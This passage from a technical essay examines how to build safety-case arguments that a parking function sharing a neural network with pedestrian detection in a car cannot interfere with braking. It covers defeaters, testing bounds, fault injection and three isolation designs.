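An outside checker is therefore the better choice for any rule that engineers can state in measured distances and speeds, because its guarantee still holds after the model is retrained. For dangers that only a learned model can recognise, a probe can provide information that an outside checker may lack, with little extra computation. Engineers can use that information without relying on it if the probe's alarm is allowed to slow the car down but the absence of an alarm can never cancel a braking command from another channel. A broken probe could then cause needless slowing, but it could not stop the car from braking.

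## What would a credible non-interference argument for a learned model have to show?

An outside checker can protect the car without any argument about the inside of the network. But developers who want pedestrian detection and parking to share one model, with only pedestrian detection at ASIL D, have to argue that the parking function cannot disturb braking. Assessors expect to find that argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

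### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a claim, such as "parking never lowers the pedestrian score by more than 0.1". Engineers divide it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test report or a proof. An argument explains why the evidence or the narrower claims are enough to support a claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) uses the terms claims, evidence and arguments. Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety cases, calls them goals, solutions and strategies, and adds boxes for context and assumptions.

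Engineers call a reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, for example an image on which the parking function lowers the score by 0.3. An undercutting defeater removes support for the claim without showing that it is false. If the claim rests on a million test images and none of them shows a huge empty lot, the claim may still be true, but the tests no longer justify it.

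According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), engineers must refute a defeater with evidence, or else change the argument or the system. The case is incomplete until they have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives the example of concluding that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. A developer makes the same mistake by concluding that parking cannot disturb braking because it has never yet done so. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues say that engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and have no standard for documenting them. They propose recording each defeater on a structured card.

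Researchers disagree about how strict the argument has to be. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, call an argument sound if experts judge that the remaining uncertainty is low enough. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, want a proof that the conclusion follows from the premises. They studied a pedestrian detector that draws boxes around people, and a program that enlarges each box to add a safety margin. Their first argument had two premises: the training images faithfully represent real driving, and on those images the enlarged boxes always cover the labelled boxes. These premises did not prove that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrian, because the labelled boxes might not cover the whole pedestrian. They had to add the claim that the labelled boxes do.

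### Safety cases for a single function

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a six-stage method for building the safety case of one learned component. Engineers define the component's role in the car, turn the car's safety requirements into requirements on the network, and set requirements for the data. They then train the network, verify it on new data and check it on the car's own hardware. Each stage comes with an argument pattern whose blanks the engineers fill in.

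The example network detects stop signs. It must find a sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Engineers translate these requirements into a score of at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a combined measure of how well the network finds and locates objects. The network must reach that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.

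*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the same example for BSI, the British standards body. The roughly 52,000 images come from German roads, so the engineers remove signs that British roads do not have, and they also add artificial rain, fog and glare. People who took no part in the development assemble the verification images, which include hard combinations such as fog with a half-hidden sign.

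Both works are useful templates for showing that a detector performs well, but their requirements are averages. A car approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h and taking ten frames a second records about 58 frames over the last 80 metres. If engineers calculate the 95% over all frames in the test set, a detector can pass whether it misses about three scattered frames per sign, which is harmless, or every frame of one sign in twenty.

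Neither work covers a second function in the same network, and Hawkins assumes that engineers handle hardware and platform faults elsewhere. ISO/PAS 8800 does require verification to give confidence that the system has no unintended functions or properties. A link from parking to braking would be an unintended property, but performance and robustness tests can easily miss it.

### Six claims and what would defeat them

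For the running example, the top claim could be that no fault or permitted change in the parking function can make the car miss a pedestrian it would otherwise have braked for. It needs support from six narrower claims:

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Boundary:** the specification covers the pedestrian function and everything it uses | A list of its inputs, stored numbers and calculation steps, with the permitted change in its output | A number outside the list that the function needs |
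| **Channels:** the list of routes into the function is complete | A trace of the program that runs in the car | A route that nobody declared |
| **Run-time influence:** it is zero, or within a limit, for the worst input | A structure with no path, or a proven limit | One image and one parking state that exceed the limit |
| **Training influence:** training or updating parking cannot change the function | A training procedure that keeps parking data away from its weights, and identical weights after test runs with different parking data | Any difference between those weights |
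| **Common causes:** the analysis covers shared data, sensors, tools and hardware | A dependent failure analysis and measured rates of joint failure | An unlisted shared cause, or more joint failures than assumed |
| **Rechecking:** the argument holds for the version now in the car | A check after every retraining, compression or fine-tuning | A released model that differs from the one the engineers checked |

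Developers should fix the boundary of the braking function before they test anything. Otherwise, if a test finds interference, they can widen the boundary until the interfering weights count as part of braking. This would not make the car safer, though they would have to build everything inside the new boundary to ASIL D.

The specification also needs a number, ε, for how much parking may change the pedestrian score. Suppose the car brakes above 0.5 and ε is 0.1. After a parking update, a test image that scored above 0.6 will still score above 0.5 and trigger the brakes, and one that scored below 0.4 will still not trigger them. The engineers therefore have to repeat only the tests that scored between 0.4 and 0.6, provided the limit holds for every image and for the new parking weights.

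A diagram of the network is not enough to list the channels, because rescaling, attention, number formats and batches can all carry influence without a connecting weight. In networks built from experts, the router is one route, and Tiwari and colleagues point to another, the rule that combines the experts' results. Engineers can search for arithmetic routes by replacing every parking value with the error value "not a number", which spreads through additions and multiplications. If the pedestrian score also becomes "not a number", there is a route. The test can miss routes through comparisons, because some comparisons discard the error value, and it does not detect delays.

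Averages are especially misleading for run-time influence. Roland and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens and found that removing one of their modules raised it mainly on a small set of tokens specific to the module's subject. That is a good result for a module that developers want to remove, but a small average effect of the parking function on braking could likewise hide a large effect in a few situations.

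Comparing training runs has a similar weakness. Two runs with different parking data can reveal an influence, but they cannot rule it out for all other data. The argument therefore has to rest mainly on the training procedure, for example on freezing the pedestrian weights. If the developers train both parts together, they need to check every step the parts share. Roland's team removed one hidden link by giving each part of the network its own optimizer, the program that turns gradients into weight changes.

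A non-interference argument would also have to cover any earlier training of the weights. In the stop-sign example, the engineers start from a network trained for an autonomous truck, possibly by another company or team, and justify this by the similarity of the driving scenes. The truck's training data would have shaped the critical weights, so the engineers would have to declare that data and assess it along with their own.

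Someone could also deliberately plant a fault in the parking data, such as a sticker pattern that makes the network overlook people. Wurm classifies how hard it is to find such a trigger when each of its values comes from a fixed set. A tool has to find one pattern that works on all the images, and in the worst case this is harder than checking that small changes to an image do no harm. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no manageable number of those simpler checks can replace the search. Keeping parking data away from the pedestrian weights is easier than searching the finished network for every effect that data might have had.

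Freedom from interference does not strictly require the claim about common causes, because the coexistence rule allows one event to stop both functions. But the safety case for the whole car usually also relies on a second detector or a fallback. If the same annotators labelled the images for both detectors, the car would lose its redundancy even if the network passed every interference test. Analysing common causes also shows which shared tools could damage braking directly, such as a program that compresses both functions in one step.

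### After every change

Developers often compress a network before installing it. In the AMLAS example, the car needs a lighter software library that stores weights with less precision, so Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification on the car's hardware. If the network performs two functions, the engineers must also repeat the search for channels between them. Compression can introduce a shared step size that was not in the original network, and the detector's average score might not reveal it.

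*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes tracing each change through the safety argument to find the parts engineers must redo. It adds that they may need to repeat some tests anyway, because the argument can have gaps. A parking update that leaves every number inside the boundary unchanged would affect only a few claims, while retraining the whole network would affect nearly all of them.

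An argument can also go out of date even if the weights don't change. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers discovered new hazards only after it entered clinical use, including a correct diagnosis with too little of the tissue marked. In the car, someone might later use the parking output to choose the driving speed. Parking would then have its own safety function, and QM would no longer be enough.

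### What testing can carry

Testing can put a limit on how often something happens. Suppose a failure has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np is about 3, and the bound is

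p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, and n is above 30, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A bound of one in a million requires three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, engineers need about 4.7 million trials in total for the same bound.

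The trials also have to be independent and representative. If each pedestrian appears in 50 consecutive images, three million images contain only 60,000 encounters, and the bound could be as weak as one in 20,000. If a real emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours of driving, encountering three million of them would take three billion hours. Developers therefore have to use recorded or simulated scenes, and the safety case then needs a further claim that those scenes resemble real traffic.

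Interference is easier to test than braking because the test can use any image. The engineers run the network twice on the same image, with different parking inputs or weights, and compare the pedestrian scores. A computer that processes 100 images a second can test three million pairs in about 17 hours. If no pair's scores differ by more than ε, harmful interference probably affects fewer than one in a million such pairs.

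That result still doesn't cover the worst case. If a harmful combination occurs once in ten million pairs, a test of three million pairs has a 74% chance of missing it. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how many images the cars process. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each check ten images a second would encounter the combination about 36 times an hour. Not every case would put a pedestrian in danger, but the developers would have to show how many would.

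### Breaking the parking function on purpose

The parking function works in most random trials, but the top claim also covers cases where it has failed. Engineers therefore need fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults and observing the results. *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard* explains that this tests safety measures that normal operation never triggers. A table in Rapita Systems' *Discover ISO 26262* lists the method as recommended for ASIL A to C and highly recommended for ASIL D.

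In the invented network, the pedestrian score is p = u − 0.3v, and the free-space value v stays between 0 and 1 in every test image. Suppose v depends on a parking weight of 0.5, stored as a 32-bit number. If a memory fault flips the highest bit of its exponent, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the next free parking space pushes p far below zero. A range check on v would prevent this. But the test images never trigger the check, so only an injected fault can show that it works.

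Tools for injecting faults into learned models already exist. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) presents one that lets engineers set the number, type and location of the faults in advance. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020) describes experiments on four image networks, some trained on traffic signs, and shows how to find the layers where a fault does the most damage. Such experiments usually measure how a hardware fault affects a network's output. To test isolation, engineers would instead inject faults into the parking part and measure the pedestrian score.

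Besides flipping bits, the engineers should install parking modules with weights from a failed training run or from training on mislabeled images, since a parking team could deliver either. They can test every single-bit memory fault. A parking module with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million bits, and a computer could flip each in turn and test the result on a small set of images. But there are about 500 trillion pairs of bits, too many to test this way, and the tests must be repeated for every new version of the module.

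Fault injection is best at finding evidence against a non-interference claim. A single injected fault that changes the braking decision refutes the claim, but even after a million harmless faults, others remain untested. To cover every fault, engineers need a proof that holds whatever values the parking weights take. They can then use fault injection to test whether the installed program matches the proof's assumptions.

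### The claims applied to three designs

The first design is the original running example, with a shared backbone and two heads. In the second, a core serves braking and a gradient-routed module serves parking. The third has two streams, and the developers train and freeze the pedestrian stream before they train the parking stream.

| Claim | Shared backbone | Gradient-routed parking module | Two streams, pedestrian stream frozen |
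|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Yes, but it includes the whole backbone | Yes: the core and the pedestrian head | Yes: the pedestrian stream and its head |
| Channels | Yes, but in joint training every backbone weight is one | Hard, because all later layers can read what the module writes | Yes, the list is short and designers can close each route |
| Run-time influence | Zero from the parking head | No proven limit | Zero if rescaling, attention, number formats and batches are separate |
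| Training influence | No, except while the backbone is frozen | Only if parking data never reaches the core, even indirectly | Zero while the stream stays frozen |
| Common causes | Needs its own analysis | Needs its own analysis | Needs its own analysis |
| Rechecking after a parking update | Repeat all braking tests if the backbone changed | Repeat all braking tests | Compare the stored numbers and the program |

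The shared backbone does well on run-time influence only because everything that could disturb braking is already treated as part of the braking function. It suits developers who seldom retrain the backbone, because retraining invalidates the earlier evidence.

Gradient routing lets developers control where parking knowledge goes, and the measured leakage and average effects in language models are small. But neither measurement establishes an upper limit on the change in a single pedestrian score. A range check on what the module writes could supply part of that limit. Engineers would then have to prove how far values within that range can move the score through all the later layers, and present tools cannot do this for a large transformer.

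Only the two-stream design can support the claims about run-time and training influence without relying on samples, and it is also the simplest to recheck. However, its pedestrian stream has to be a complete detector that learns nothing from parking images. None of the three designs removes the common causes of failure, because all three use the same camera and usually the same chip.

### Is isolation the wrong aim?

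A critic could reply that passengers and pedestrians care how often the car fails, whatever the cause. If a shared network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and an isolated one misses two, the shared network is safer. On this view, the developers should base their safety argument on the whole model's performance instead of trying to show isolation.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) offer a method for such an argument in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They estimate the probability that the network misclassifies a random input, weighting each kind of input by how often it occurs in use (the operational profile). They consider a guarantee for every possible input unnecessary and unrealistic, since every practical application accepts some risk.

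An invented calculation shows how this works. Suppose 99.9% of encounters with pedestrians happen on ordinary streets, where the network misses one in a million. The other 0.1% happen beside huge empty lots, where it misses one in 100. The overall rate is

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million. If the company then sells the car in a region where 1% of encounters happen beside such lots, the rate rises to about 101 in a million, although the network is the same. A proven limit on parking's influence does not change with the region.

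Updates are the greater difficulty, because a measured failure rate applies to only one version of the network. If the parking team releases a new version every week and each needs three million trials, the company has to run 156 million trials a year. With a frozen pedestrian stream, it runs three million once and then compares stored numbers. Isolation also means the developers don't have to build the parking function to ASIL D. But *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* warns that freedom from interference can be hard to establish in the centralised computers typical of automated vehicles.

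Developers who rarely update the model and can build all of it to ASIL D do not need isolation. Isolation would also be hard to defend if it made the detector clearly worse, because the detector would certainly miss more pedestrians, while the interference that isolation prevents may be rare. The choice depends on how much isolation reduces the detector's accuracy and how often the other functions change.

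Isolation also doesn't show that the isolated function is correct. A pedestrian stream that always outputs zero would satisfy the claims about run-time and training influence, but the car would never brake for pedestrians. For the rest of the safety case, which AMLAS covers, the developers still need suitable requirements, representative images, accurate labels and independent verification. If the labels leave out people half hidden by parked cars, an isolated detector will still learn to miss them.
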